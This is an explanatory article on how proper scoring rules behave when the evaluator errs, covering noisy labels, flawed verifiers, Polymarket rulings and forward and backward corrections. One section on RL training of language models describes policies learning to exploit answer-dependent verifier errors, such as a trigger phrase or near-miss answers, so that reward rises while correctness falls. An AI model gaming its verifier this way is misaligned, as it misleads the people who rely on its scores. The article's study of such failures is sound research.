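# Proper scoring rules when the evaluator is wrong: noisy labels, flawed verifiers and the corrections for them

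## What does a proper scoring rule promise, and what does it assume about the grader?

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast by turning the reported probability and the observed outcome into a score. The useful ones are *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. Meteorologists have graded rain forecasts this way since 1950, forecasting tournaments use such rules to rank entrants, and the log loss that engineers minimise when training a classifier is also strictly proper.

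The theory assumes that the outcome used in the score is what really happened, but often it isn't. The evaluator, meaning whatever supplies that outcome, can be a person, an instrument, a program or another AI model, and all of these make mistakes. For example, a rain gauge can miss drizzle, an annotator can mislabel a photograph, and a program that marks mathematics can reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". The damage depends more on the pattern of the mistakes than on their number.

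### Grading a rain forecast

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *q* of rain tomorrow, and let *y* = 1 if it rains and *y* = 0 if it stays dry. The Brier rule gives a penalty of (q − y)², so a forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't, which is about 0.36 and 1.20 for the same forecast. The logarithmic rule penalises misplaced certainty much more heavily. If a forecaster reports zero and it rains, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, while the Brier penalty is 1, its maximum. Lower scores are better under both rules. Some authors flip the sign and maximise the score instead, which is equivalent.

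Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had a practical complaint in mind. Forecasters were gaming the verification systems of the day, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, remarked that working out which forecast would score well is often easier than working out the weather. He illustrated his cure with ten actual forecasts, made on occasions of which three turned out wet. Someone with no ability to tell one occasion from another does best by putting down 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42. Putting down 0.2 every time gives 0.44. The real forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice what the formula above gives.)

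The proof that honesty is best takes three lines. Let *p* be the true probability of rain. With probability *p* it rains and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it stays dry and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= q² − 2pq + p
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't contain *q*, so the forecaster's report can't change it. The first is zero at q = p and positive everywhere else. With p = 0.3, the second term is 0.21 and reporting 0.2 adds 0.01. Doubling the totals, 0.21 and 0.22, gives Brier's own figures of 0.42 and 0.44. For the logarithmic rule, the derivative of the expected penalty is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. Bröcker (2018), in *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression*, gives the amount a wrong report adds to the expected penalty under each rule. Under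 the Brier rule it is (q − p)², and under the logarithmic rule it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One is the absolute error |q − y|, whose expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q. When *p* is 0.7, this decreases as *q* rises to 1, so a forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely minimizes the expected error by reporting that rain is certain.

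The general definition covers any kind of outcome. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty when the forecaster reports the distribution *P* and the outcome comes from the distribution *Q*. The rule is strictly proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every *P* and *Q*, with equality only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, motivate the condition with a tournament in which an agent believes *Q* and picks the report with the smallest expected penalty. Here *Q* is the agent's belief, so the rule encourages an honest report, but the forecast will still be bad if the agent is badly informed. The guarantee also holds only in expectation. On a single wet day, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 0.7 would have received a smaller penalty for reporting 1.0.

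The proof uses the weights *p* and 1 − *p* because it assumes that *y* records whether it actually rained. If *y* instead comes from an evaluator that returns a yes with probability *r*, the weights become *r* and 1 − *r*, and the same three lines put the minimum at *q* = *r*. A strictly proper rule rewards the forecaster for reporting the true probability of whatever outcome is scored, and that is guaranteed to be the probability of rain only if the evaluator is accurate.

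### The event, the label and the verdict

The word "outcome" can mean three different things: the event, such as whether rain fell on the airport between noon and six; the recorded label, which the observer or gauge put in the log; and the evaluator's verdict, the yes or no that enters the formula. In weather verification, the scoring program usually just reads the log, so the label and verdict are the same.

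The event, the label and the verdict are distinct when a program marks a language model's answer to a mathematics problem. The event is that the answer is correct, the label is the reference answer in the dataset, and the verdict is what the program returns after comparing the model's answer with the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such programs, reports errors in both labels and verdicts. Wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming exercises, and even a flawless checker would reproduce those label errors. Another audit found errors in the checking, although the references were correct. Four configurations of popular mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

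The event being forecast also has to be defined. Gupta and Joshi point out that when a model reaches the right number through invalid steps, marking the answer correct is an error if we care about the reasoning, but not if we care only about the number. A grader's error rate therefore means little until we specify what counts as correct.

### Two error rates

The simplest model of a fallible evaluator has two numbers in it. The false positive rate *a* is the probability of a yes when the truth is no. The false negative rate *b* is the probability of a no when the truth is yes. A yes can then arise in two ways, from a true case that the evaluator accepts or from a false case that slips through:

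r = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)
= a + (1 − a − b)p
= a + Jp.

True cases get a yes with probability 1 − *b* and false ones with probability *a*. The difference between these probabilities, *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, is Youden's index. The acceptance probability is *r*.

| Evaluator | *a* | *b* | *J* | *r* at p = 0.1 | *r* at p = 0.5 | *r* at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
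| Lenient | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Strict | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Useless | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Inverted | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The lenient and the strict evaluator have the same *J* but distort in opposite directions. The useless one returns a yes 80% of the time whatever the truth is. Liu and Chen (2018) prove in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that, in general, the verdict is statistically independent of the truth exactly when the two error rates sum to 1. The inverted evaluator is better than the useless one because anyone who knows it is inverted can read its yes as a no.

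Both rates are conditional on the truth. A false positive rate of 0.3 means that the evaluator accepts 30% of the false cases, not that 30% of its yeses are wrong. In the lenient row at p = 0.1, the evaluator accepts 37 cases in 100, 10 of them true and 27 false, so nearly three-quarters of its yeses are wrong.

### Incentives and training signals

One use of scores is to motivate a person who already has a belief and chooses what to report. Economists call a reward scheme *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is a best choice, but this guarantee can be strong or weak. The strong guarantee is that honesty is best whatever anybody else does. A forecaster has it if a strictly proper rule scores her against the true outcome and her pay depends only on her own score. The weak guarantee holds only when the other participants are honest too; if some of them misreport, a participant may gain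 by misreporting as well. Liu and Chen describe the weak guarantee as the usual one in peer prediction, where no truth is available and the scheme rewards each report by its statistical relation to other people's reports.

The other use of a proper scoring rule is to fit a model. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average penalty over the data. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, explain that a strictly proper rule suits this because the best-scoring parameters approach the true ones as the sample grows, provided the model family contains the true distribution. Fitting with the logarithmic rule is ordinary maximum likelihood estimation.

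A bad evaluator affects a forecaster and a fitted model differently. A forecaster who doesn't know that the gauge misses drizzle keeps reporting *p* and scores worse than she should. She changes her report only once she knows, or infers from her scores, how the gauge errs. But if a flexible enough model is fitted to enough of the gauge's records, its output settles near *r* even if nobody suspects that the records are wrong.

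Language models add a third arrangement, in which the score rewards whole answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". It replaces the reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, with a verifier that marks each answer correct (1) or incorrect (0). The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over answers. It produces several answers to a question, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make the answers marked correct more likely. The algorithm does this by following a *policy gradient*. For each sampled answer, it finds the direction in parameter space that raises the answer's log-probability, multiplies that direction by a weight, and moves the parameters along the average. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, calculates the weight by taking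 the answer's reward, subtracting the mean reward for all the sampled answers to the same question, and dividing by the standard deviation of those rewards. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this avoids training a second network to estimate the expected reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sampled 16 answers per question. It graded mathematics by comparing final answers with a reference, and code by running test cases. If 4 of the 16 answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every weight is zero and the question contributes no reward signal.

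This 0-or-1 reward is not a scoring rule, because nobody reports a probability. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster whose evaluator accepts with probability 0.8 does best to report 0.8, but a policy rewarded with 1 for each acceptance does best to put all its probability on whichever answers the verifier is most likely to accept. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combined the two by having a model state its confidence next to its answer and subtracting a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. In one of its experiments, the "true outcome" in that penalty was determined by an exact string match.

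The standard update does not give less weight to a doubtful grade. *DeepSeekMath* notes that existing methods treat the reward as fully reliable, even though about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a mathematics dataset carefully labeled by trained annotators, are wrong.

### Random errors and answer-dependent errors

The formula r = a + Jp treats *a* and *b* as constants, which holds if errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise: once the truth about an answer is fixed, the chance of an error depends neither on the question nor on what the answer looks like. Every wrong answer then has the same chance *a* of being accepted, so a policy can't learn to produce wrong answers that are more likely to pass. As long as *J* is positive, correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy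 Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two of the corrections for errors of this kind.

An answer-dependent error has a probability that varies with features of the answer. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that wrongly accept any output containing a particular word, or any number close enough to the right one. They call such errors systematic, as opposed to random noise. For some purposes, it is useful to separate systematic errors that the forecast can influence from those it can't. A rain gauge that misses drizzle errs more on some days than on others, but no forecast can influence it. If an observer reads the forecast before deciding whether a few drops count as rain, the forecast affects the verdict.

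A made-up example shows why averages are a poor guide here. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, and otherwise accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects all wrong ones. At the start of training, 1% of the model's wrong answers contain the phrase. An audit would find *a* = 0.01, *b* = 0.1 and *J* = 0.89, which look excellent. But a wrong answer with the phrase always earns 1, while a correct answer without it earns 0.9 on average. If the phrase turns up often enough in the samples, training makes it more common, which raises *a*. Egashira and colleagues saw the false positive rate of the verifier that accepted near misses rise to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the conditions under which a policy's reward rises against a fixed verifier while its correctness falls.

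Most real checkers are deterministic programs that give the same answer the same mark each time, so their errors are seldom strictly random. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. They also cite a study in which checking failures clustered by question, with a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Treating errors as random is therefore an approximation that is good for some evaluators and bad for others, and a published error rate is rarely enough to tell which. Almost every rate in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a verifier used in training has to mark outputs that change as the policy learns.

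## What is the best report when labels are wrong at random?

Suppose that the evaluator's errors are random and that the forecaster knows both error rates. Under the Brier rule, her best report is the acceptance probability *r*, and the same is true of every other strictly proper rule. In general, her expected penalty for a report *q* is

r S(q, 1) + (1 − r) S(q, 0),

where S(q, 1) is the penalty after a yes and S(q, 0) the penalty after a no. Strict properness means that this expression has its only minimum where *q* equals the weight on the first term, whatever that weight is. The weight here is *r*, so the best report is

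q = r = a + Jp.

Switching to a different strictly proper rule therefore doesn't remove the shift.

### How far the report moves

If an evaluator has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, then *J* = 0.85. A forecaster who thinks rain is 90% likely should report 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.815, and one who thinks it is 50% likely should report 0.475. A forecaster who is certain of rain should report only 0.90, because the evaluator misses one wet day in ten, and one who is certain of a dry day should report 0.05.

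One probability doesn't move. Setting *r* equal to *p* gives p = a/(a + b), which is 1/3 for this evaluator. If it rains on a third of days, the evaluator turns 3.3% of all days from dry to wet and another 3.3% from wet to dry, so the errors cancel. Every other report moves towards 1/3 and keeps 85% of its distance from it:

r − 1/3 = 0.85 (p − 1/3).

Noise reliably makes the best forecast more cautious only when the two error rates are equal, which puts the unmoved point at 1/2. Suppose a rain gauge misses 30% of wet days and never records rain on a dry one, so that its unmoved point is zero. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.4 should report 0.28, which expresses more confidence in a dry day than she has.

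People often use a forecast to make a yes/no decision, for instance by calling rain whenever the probability is above one half. The report *r* is above one half when

p > (1/2 − a)/J.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the right-hand side is exactly 1/2, and someone who has only *r* makes the same predictions as someone who has *p*. If *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, it is 0.45/0.85, or about 0.529. When the true chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.529, someone who reads *r* as the chance of rain predicts a dry day, although rain is slightly more likely. This loss is minor, but the cutoff rises to 0.714 for the gauge that misses 30% of wet days.

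Even symmetric noise changes the correct cutoff for a model's output, unless that cutoff is one half. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%, and her forecasts come from a model fitted to records in which 10% of the entries are flipped. The model's output never falls below 0.10, so she takes the umbrella every day. To take it only when the actual chance of rain is at least 10%, she should use a cutoff of 0.18 on the model's output.

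### What honesty costs

A forecaster may still report *p*, perhaps because she doesn't know about the errors or because her readers want the chance of rain, not the chance that the gauge records it. Doing so raises her expected penalty from its minimum, at q = r, to its value at q = p. The size of this increase depends on the scoring rule, although the best report is r under every strictly proper rule.

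Under the Brier rule, the cost is (r − p)². Since r − p = a − (a + b)p, this can't exceed the larger of *a*² and *b*². Under the logarithmic rule, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (or relative entropy), which written out is

r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p)).

As *p* approaches 1, the denominator 1 − *p* goes to zero while 1 − *r* stays at *b* or above, so the penalty grows without bound. It also grows without bound as *p* approaches 0 if *a* is positive. With 2% of labels flipped in each direction, the penalties are as follows.

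| True probability *p* | Best report *r* | Cost of reporting *p*, Brier | Cost of reporting *p*, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.884 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.0004 | 0.044 |
| 0.9999 | 0.980 | 0.0004 | 0.087 |

At *p* = 0.999, the evaluator returns "no" about 21 times in 1,000, and only one of those is correct. For each "no", a forecaster who honestly reports *p* receives a logarithmic penalty of 6.9, compared with 3.9 if she had reported *r*. A forecaster who reports 1 for something that did happen receives an infinite penalty the first time the evaluator wrongly returns "no".

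Random label errors can put forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose the true probability is 0.999 on every question in a tournament where 2% of labels are flipped, and one entrant reports 0.999 while another reports 0.97. Against the truth, the first has the better logarithmic score by 0.026 per question. Against the noisy labels, the second has the better score by 0.042. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, explains that proper scoring rules reward good forecasts of the observations, so they can give a better score to a forecaster who is worse at forecasting the truth. He adds that scores also change with the quality of the observations, so when a service replaces its instruments, this can hide a real change in its forecasts.

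### Limiting extreme reports

A simple defence is to avoid extreme reports. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, calculate how much this helps. They mention a practical case, an earlier study that found error rates of 1–5% when a language-model search tool decided how forecasting questions had turned out.

In their example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each label has the same chance *e* of being wrong in either direction. An honest forecaster has an expected logarithmic penalty of 1/2 + e. A second forecaster reports *p* when it lies between *t* and 1 − *t*, and otherwise reports whichever of those limits is nearer. Her expected penalty is

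1/2 + e − t(1 + 2e) − log(1 − t).

Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives −(1 + 2e) + 1/(1 − t) = 0, so the best limit is

t = 2e/(1 + 2e),

and the gain over honesty is 2e − log(1 + 2e). This is positive for every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, and roughly 2e² when *e* is small. With 5% flips, the forecaster should keep her reports between 0.091 and 0.909, and she gains about 0.0047 per question.

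Limiting works because it roughly approximates reporting *r*. In the same example, reporting *r* gains 0.0069, about 50% more than limiting does. The limited forecaster still reports 0.8 when the true probability is 0.8, although the best report is 0.77. She also reports 0.909 for true probabilities of both 0.92 and 0.999, where the best reports are 0.878 and 0.949. The best limit is the average of *r* over the questions she moves to it, because under a strictly proper rule the best single report for a group of questions is their average yes rate. That average depends on how the true probabilities are distributed. If more of them were close to 0 and 1, the best limits would be nearer to 0.05 and 0.95. She doesn't need to know the distribution to calculate r = a + Jp.

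*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains that strict properness is a property of the scoring rule itself. Noisy labels therefore don't affect it and change only the distribution that the outcomes come from. Paleka and colleagues describe their result as label noise making scoring rules "not strictly proper", which is a little misleading.

The example responds to the objection that questions with a probability near 0 or 1 may be rare, or may be mislabelled less often than other questions. It addresses the first part by spreading the probabilities evenly, so few questions are extreme, and honest reports still score worse. It doesn't address the second part, because it gives every question the same flip rate, whereas "Will the sun rise tomorrow?" is probably much harder to mislabel than "Will the ceasefire hold?"

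### Error rates that vary by question

Sometimes the two error rates differ from one question to the next, but the forecaster still can't influence them. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, show that the formula for *r* then holds for each question with that question's own *a* and *b*. A forecaster who knows those rates therefore reports a + Jp. If she can't tell the questions apart, her best report is the average of *r* over the possibilities. Suppose half the questions go to a resolver who never errs, and half to one who flips 20% of the answers. For an event with a probability of 0.9, the best report is 0.9 if she knows the first resolver will handle it, 0.74 if she knows the second will, and 0.82 if she doesn't know which.

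An average error rate can be badly wrong for a particular question. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a dataset are flipped overall, but only 0.1% of the labels on easy questions. For an easy question with a true probability of 0.99, the best report is 0.989. A forecaster who applies the 5% average reports 0.941, and would have done better by ignoring the noise. Reporting the true probability of a very unlikely event can also lose very little. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and its label has the same 0.001 chance of being flipped, the best report *r* is about 0.002, and reporting 0.001 instead loses about 0.0004 in expected score under the logarithmic rule. With a constant 2% flip rate, the loss is 0.044. The large losses in the table therefore depend on near-certain questions having the same error rate as doubtful ones, and forecasters should check whether that is true of their evaluator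 before adjusting their reports.

Random label errors do less harm to classification at a threshold of one half than to the probabilities themselves. Menon and colleagues prove that if each question's flip rate is the same in both directions and below 1/2, then *r* is above one half exactly when *p* is. This holds even if the flip rates are unknown and vary between questions. They also bound a classifier's excess error, which is how much more often it errs than the best possible classifier. The excess error measured against the truth is at most 1/(1 − 2*f*) times the excess error measured against the noisy labels, where *f* is the highest flip rate on any question. The factor is 1.67 if the highest rate is 20%, and 10 if it is 45%.

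The guarantee requires the rates to be equal in both directions. If they aren't, the cutoff on *p* becomes (1/2 − a)/J, which differs from question to question because it depends on each question's rates. The guarantee also requires a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio showing that some standard methods for fitting a linear classifier can end up close to random guessing even when the noise is symmetric.

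Noise disrupts ranking more easily than it disrupts classification at a threshold of one half. Suppose one event has a probability of 0.9 and a flip rate of 30%, and another has a probability of 0.7 and a flip rate of 5%. Their acceptance probabilities are 0.66 and 0.68, so the less likely event ranks higher. Menon and colleagues find that the order is preserved if the noise is greatest for questions near p = 1/2 and falls off towards both ends, and if the difference between the two error rates meets a further condition, which always holds when the rates are equal. They think this pattern of noise is a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder cases. It is less plausible for a rain gauge, whose errors depend on factors such as wind and drop size.

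### Noisy measurements and wider forecasts

Weather services also forecast quantities such as temperature. The forecast is then a distribution, and instrument error is added to the true value instead of turning a yes into a no. *Properization* (2018) gives the matching result: if the error is independent of the true value, the unique best forecast under a strictly proper rule is the true distribution blurred by the error distribution (the convolution of the two).

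Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the thermometer adds an unbiased normal error with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Variances add, so the best forecast has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 °C. If *s* is the ratio of the error variance to the true variance, then reporting the true distribution costs

(s − log(1 + s))/2

under the logarithmic rule, which is about 0.013 here. If the forecaster could narrow the true uncertainty to 1 °C, the same thermometer would raise the cost to about 0.15. The best forecasts suffer most from a given instrument. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, remark that observation error can matter more at short range for this reason, since forecast errors are smaller there.

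Bessac and Naveau also compare a forecast whose distribution exactly matches the truth with observations that have a larger variance. The forecast appears too narrow, because observations fall outside its range more often than they should. A forecaster who widens it in response improves its score but makes it a worse forecast of the actual weather. Ferro proposed error-corrected scores to deal with this, and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) still uses them.

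Independent noise in the verification data favours forecasts that are too wide, but not every flaw does. Weather forecasters often score their forecasts against an *analysis*, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a model. An analysis can be smoother than the real atmosphere, in which case it lacks some of the variation that a good forecast should include. *HealDA* (2026) reports that standard scores improve against a smoother analysis made by machine learning, whichever forecasting system is being scored. Changing the analysis shifted the apparent skill by the equivalent of 12 to 24 hours, about as large as the differences that recent papers report between competing systems.

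### Pricing the ruling

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event is ruled to have happened and nothing otherwise. A trader who wants to make money therefore has to estimate *r*, although people commonly read the price as the probability of the event itself.

In a 2026 dispute on the platform Polymarket, the probability that an event had happened was very different from the probability that the market would record it as having happened. The contract read "MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?" The company, now called Strategy, sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but didn't disclose the sale until June 1, in a regulatory filing. According to Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026), "No" was proposed as the outcome twice, and traders disputed it both times. Polymarket then added a note to the market saying that confirmation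 after the deadline didn't count. The final decision went to a vote among holders of the UMA token, a cryptocurrency whose owners settle Polymarket's disputes.

By this time the filing was public, and there was little reason to doubt that the sale had taken place before the deadline. Yet "No" was trading at 99.8 cents, as Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reported. If the event is the sale, *p* was close to 1 and the market's estimate of *r* was about 0.002. The market resolved to "No", as the traders had expected, and in July Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reported that two investors were suing Polymarket over the ruling.

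Whether the ruling was an error depends on how the event is defined. Protos points out that the contract explicitly referred to the date of the sale, which makes the ruling a false negative. Polymarket read the event as a sale confirmed by the deadline, which makes "No" correct. Somebody who had forecast the sale with 99% confidence would have received a logarithmic penalty of 4.6 even though she was right about the sale. A low average error rate would not have helped her, because the problem was the wording of this one question.

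*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 disputes on Polymarket against 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. This isn't an error rate, since traders can dispute a correct outcome and let a wrong one pass. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports that UMA fines token holders who vote with the minority. The rule is meant to push them towards the correct outcome, but it also gives them a reason to predict how the others will vote as well as judge the facts.

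## Which corrections restore truthful reporting when the error rates are known?

Random errors in the evaluator's verdicts move a forecaster's best report from *p* to *r* = *a* + *Jp*. A tournament organiser who knows both error rates can make *p* the best report again. She can either convert each report from *p* to *a* + *Jp* before scoring it (forward correction) or adjust the score to cancel the errors' average effect (backward correction). Neither works if *J* = 0, because the verdicts then carry no information about the truth.

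### Adding the noise to the report

Let *z* be the evaluator's verdict, 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. When a forecaster reports *q*, the organiser works out how often the evaluator would say yes if *q* were true, which is a + Jq, and charges the penalty S(a + Jq, z). The expected penalty is

r S(a + Jq, 1) + (1 − r) S(a + Jq, 0).

Because *S* is strictly proper, this is smallest only when a + Jq = r. Since r = a + Jp and *J* isn't zero, the best report is q = p.

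For the evaluator with *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, forward correction changes a report of 0.9 to 0.815, and the Brier penalty is 0.034 after a yes and 0.664 after a no. Under the logarithmic rule, forward correction also prevents infinite penalties, provided both error rates are positive. A report of 1 becomes 0.90, so the penalty is −log 0.90, or about 0.11, after a yes and −log 0.10, or about 2.30, after a no.

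*Properization* gives a general recipe that covers this case. For any scoring rule, the organiser finds the report that scores best under each belief, then replaces the forecaster's stated belief with the best report for it. Honesty is then a best choice. The paper also shows that a 2012 proposal for weather forecasts, which blurred the observation instead of the forecast, adds the instrument's error twice, because the observation already contains it. For the thermometer with a 1 °C error, this raises the best forecast's standard deviation from 2.24 °C with no correction to √6, or about 2.45 °C, further from the true 2 °C.

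### Removing the noise from the score

Backward correction leaves the report alone and changes the penalties. The organiser wants a penalty F(q, 1) after a yes and F(q, 0) after a no that average out to the clean penalty, whether it rained or not. On a wet day the evaluator says yes with probability 1 − b, and on a dry day with probability *a*, so the requirements are

(1 − b)F(q, 1) + bF(q, 0) = S(q, 1)
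aF(q, 1) + (1 − a)F(q, 0) = S(q, 0).

Solving them gives

F(q, 1) = [(1 − a)S(q, 1) − bS(q, 0)]/J
F(q, 0) = [(1 − b)S(q, 0) − aS(q, 1)]/J.

For a wet day, substituting these into the first equation cancels the terms in S(q, 0) and leaves S(q, 1) multiplied by [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab]/J. The bracket equals 1 − a − b, which is J, so the result is S(q, 1). On a dry day, the terms in S(q, 1) cancel in the same way and leave S(q, 0). Since the average is right for each outcome, the expected penalty over both is p S(q, 1) + (1 − p) S(q, 0). This is the clean expected penalty, and its only minimum is at q = p.

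For the same evaluator and a report of 0.9, the clean Brier penalties are 0.01 and 0.81. The corrected ones are

F(0.9, 1) = (0.95 × 0.01 − 0.10 × 0.81)/0.85 = −0.084
F(0.9, 0) = (0.90 × 0.81 − 0.05 × 0.01)/0.85 = 0.857.

If the true probability is also 0.9, the evaluator says yes with probability 0.815, and the average penalty is 0.815 × (−0.084) + 0.185 × 0.857 = 0.09, the same as with correct labels. The penalty after a yes is negative, unlike an ordinary squared error, because it offsets the large penalty the forecaster receives on wet days when the evaluator wrongly says no.

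Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, give this kind of rule a general definition. A rule φ(q, z) is a surrogate scoring rule if there is a strictly proper rule *S* and a strictly increasing function *f* such that

E[φ(q, z)] = f(E[S(q, y)])

for every report, every true probability and every pair of error rates that doesn't sum to 1. The left side averages over noisy verdicts and the right side over true outcomes. Because *f* is increasing, a forecast that does better on average against the truth also does better on average against the verdicts. Backward correction meets the definition in the simplest way, with *f* leaving its input unchanged. Liu and colleagues use it as a component in schemes that score people against each other's forecasts.

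Liu and colleagues credit the formula to Natarajan and colleagues (2013), who derived it for training classifiers on noisy labels and proved it for error rates that sum to less than 1. The proof by Liu and colleagues also covers inverted evaluators, whose error rates sum to more than 1. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.6, for example, a report of 0.9 receives a penalty of 1.61 after a yes and −1.06 after a no, because a no from this evaluator is evidence of rain.

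### What each correction costs

The table gives the Brier penalties for a report of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.9.

| Scoring | Penalty after a yes | Penalty after a no | Average | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 0.9 |
| Noisy verdict, uncorrected | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.158 | 0.815 |
| Forward | 0.034 | 0.664 | 0.151 | 0.9 |
| Backward | −0.084 | 0.857 | 0.090 | 0.9 |

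Forward correction makes truthful reporting the best strategy again, but the score still depends on the evaluator's error rates. If the organiser switches to an evaluator that flips 20% of outcomes in each direction, the same perfect forecaster's average rises from 0.151 to 0.192, and she appears to have got worse. Her average under backward correction is 0.090 with either evaluator. Ferro wanted a score that removes both the incentive to misreport and the dependence on the quality of the observations, and only backward correction does this.

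Under the Brier rule, the two corrections are otherwise closer than they look. Define a corrected label

ŷ = (z − a)/J.

For this evaluator, ŷ is 1.118 after a yes and −0.059 after a no, and averages exactly 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones. The forward penalty is (a + Jq − z)², which equals J²(q − ŷ)². The backward penalty is (q − ŷ)² plus a term that doesn't contain *q*. On any question, the difference between two forecasters' forward penalties is therefore *J*² times the difference between their backward penalties, so the two corrections always rank the forecasters the same way if the error rates are the same on every question.

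This doesn't hold for the logarithmic rule. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9, and one forecaster reports 1 while another reports 0.5. Scored on the true outcome, the first forecaster has an infinite expected penalty and loses. With forward correction she wins, because her expected penalty is only 0.03 above the minimum, while the second forecaster's is 0.25 above it. Forward correction still makes 0.9 the best report, but it penalises unjustified certainty much less than the clean logarithmic rule does, so an organiser who chose the logarithmic rule for its severity would lose some of that severity.

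Backward correction has a different cost, which is luck. It divides the gap between the two penalties by *J*, and Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the corrected score for a given report is

r(1 − r)[S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]²/J².

With a perfect evaluator, the variance of the score would be p(1 − p)[S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]². At p = 0.9, the correction multiplies this variance by 2.3, so the organiser needs 2.3 times as many such questions for an equally precise average. The factor is 1.4 at p = 0.5 and 13.5 at p = 0.99, where most of the evaluator's "no" verdicts are mistakes. Under the Brier rule, forward correction doesn't avoid the need for more questions when the aim is to tell two forecasters apart, because it shrinks the difference between their scores and the noise in that difference by the same factor.

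Extra variance can also affect what people report. The guarantee of honesty holds when forecasters care only about their expected penalty, but someone paid by the score may also dislike risk. Suppose a forecaster minimises the expected Brier penalty plus its variance, and believes the probability is 0.9. Even with a perfect evaluator she reports 0.79, because moving towards one half narrows the gap between the penalties for the two outcomes. She reports 0.76 under forward correction and 0.72 under backward correction. Paying her for her average score over many questions would reduce the problem, because chance variation partly averages out.

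### Training on noisy labels

The forward method can make a model fitted to noisy labels predict *p* instead of *r*. An engineer calculates the training loss on a + Jq, where *q* is the model's output, and uses *q* itself as the prediction once training is over. Training pushes a + Jq towards *r*, which pushes *q* towards *p*, so decision cutoffs need no adjustment for the noise.

She could also train the model in the ordinary way and convert its output afterwards with (r − a)/J. Both methods give the same answer with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but when data is limited, the fitted value can fall outside the range from *a* to 1 − b, and the conversion then gives a probability below 0 or above 1. Forward correction avoids this because *q* is always a probability.

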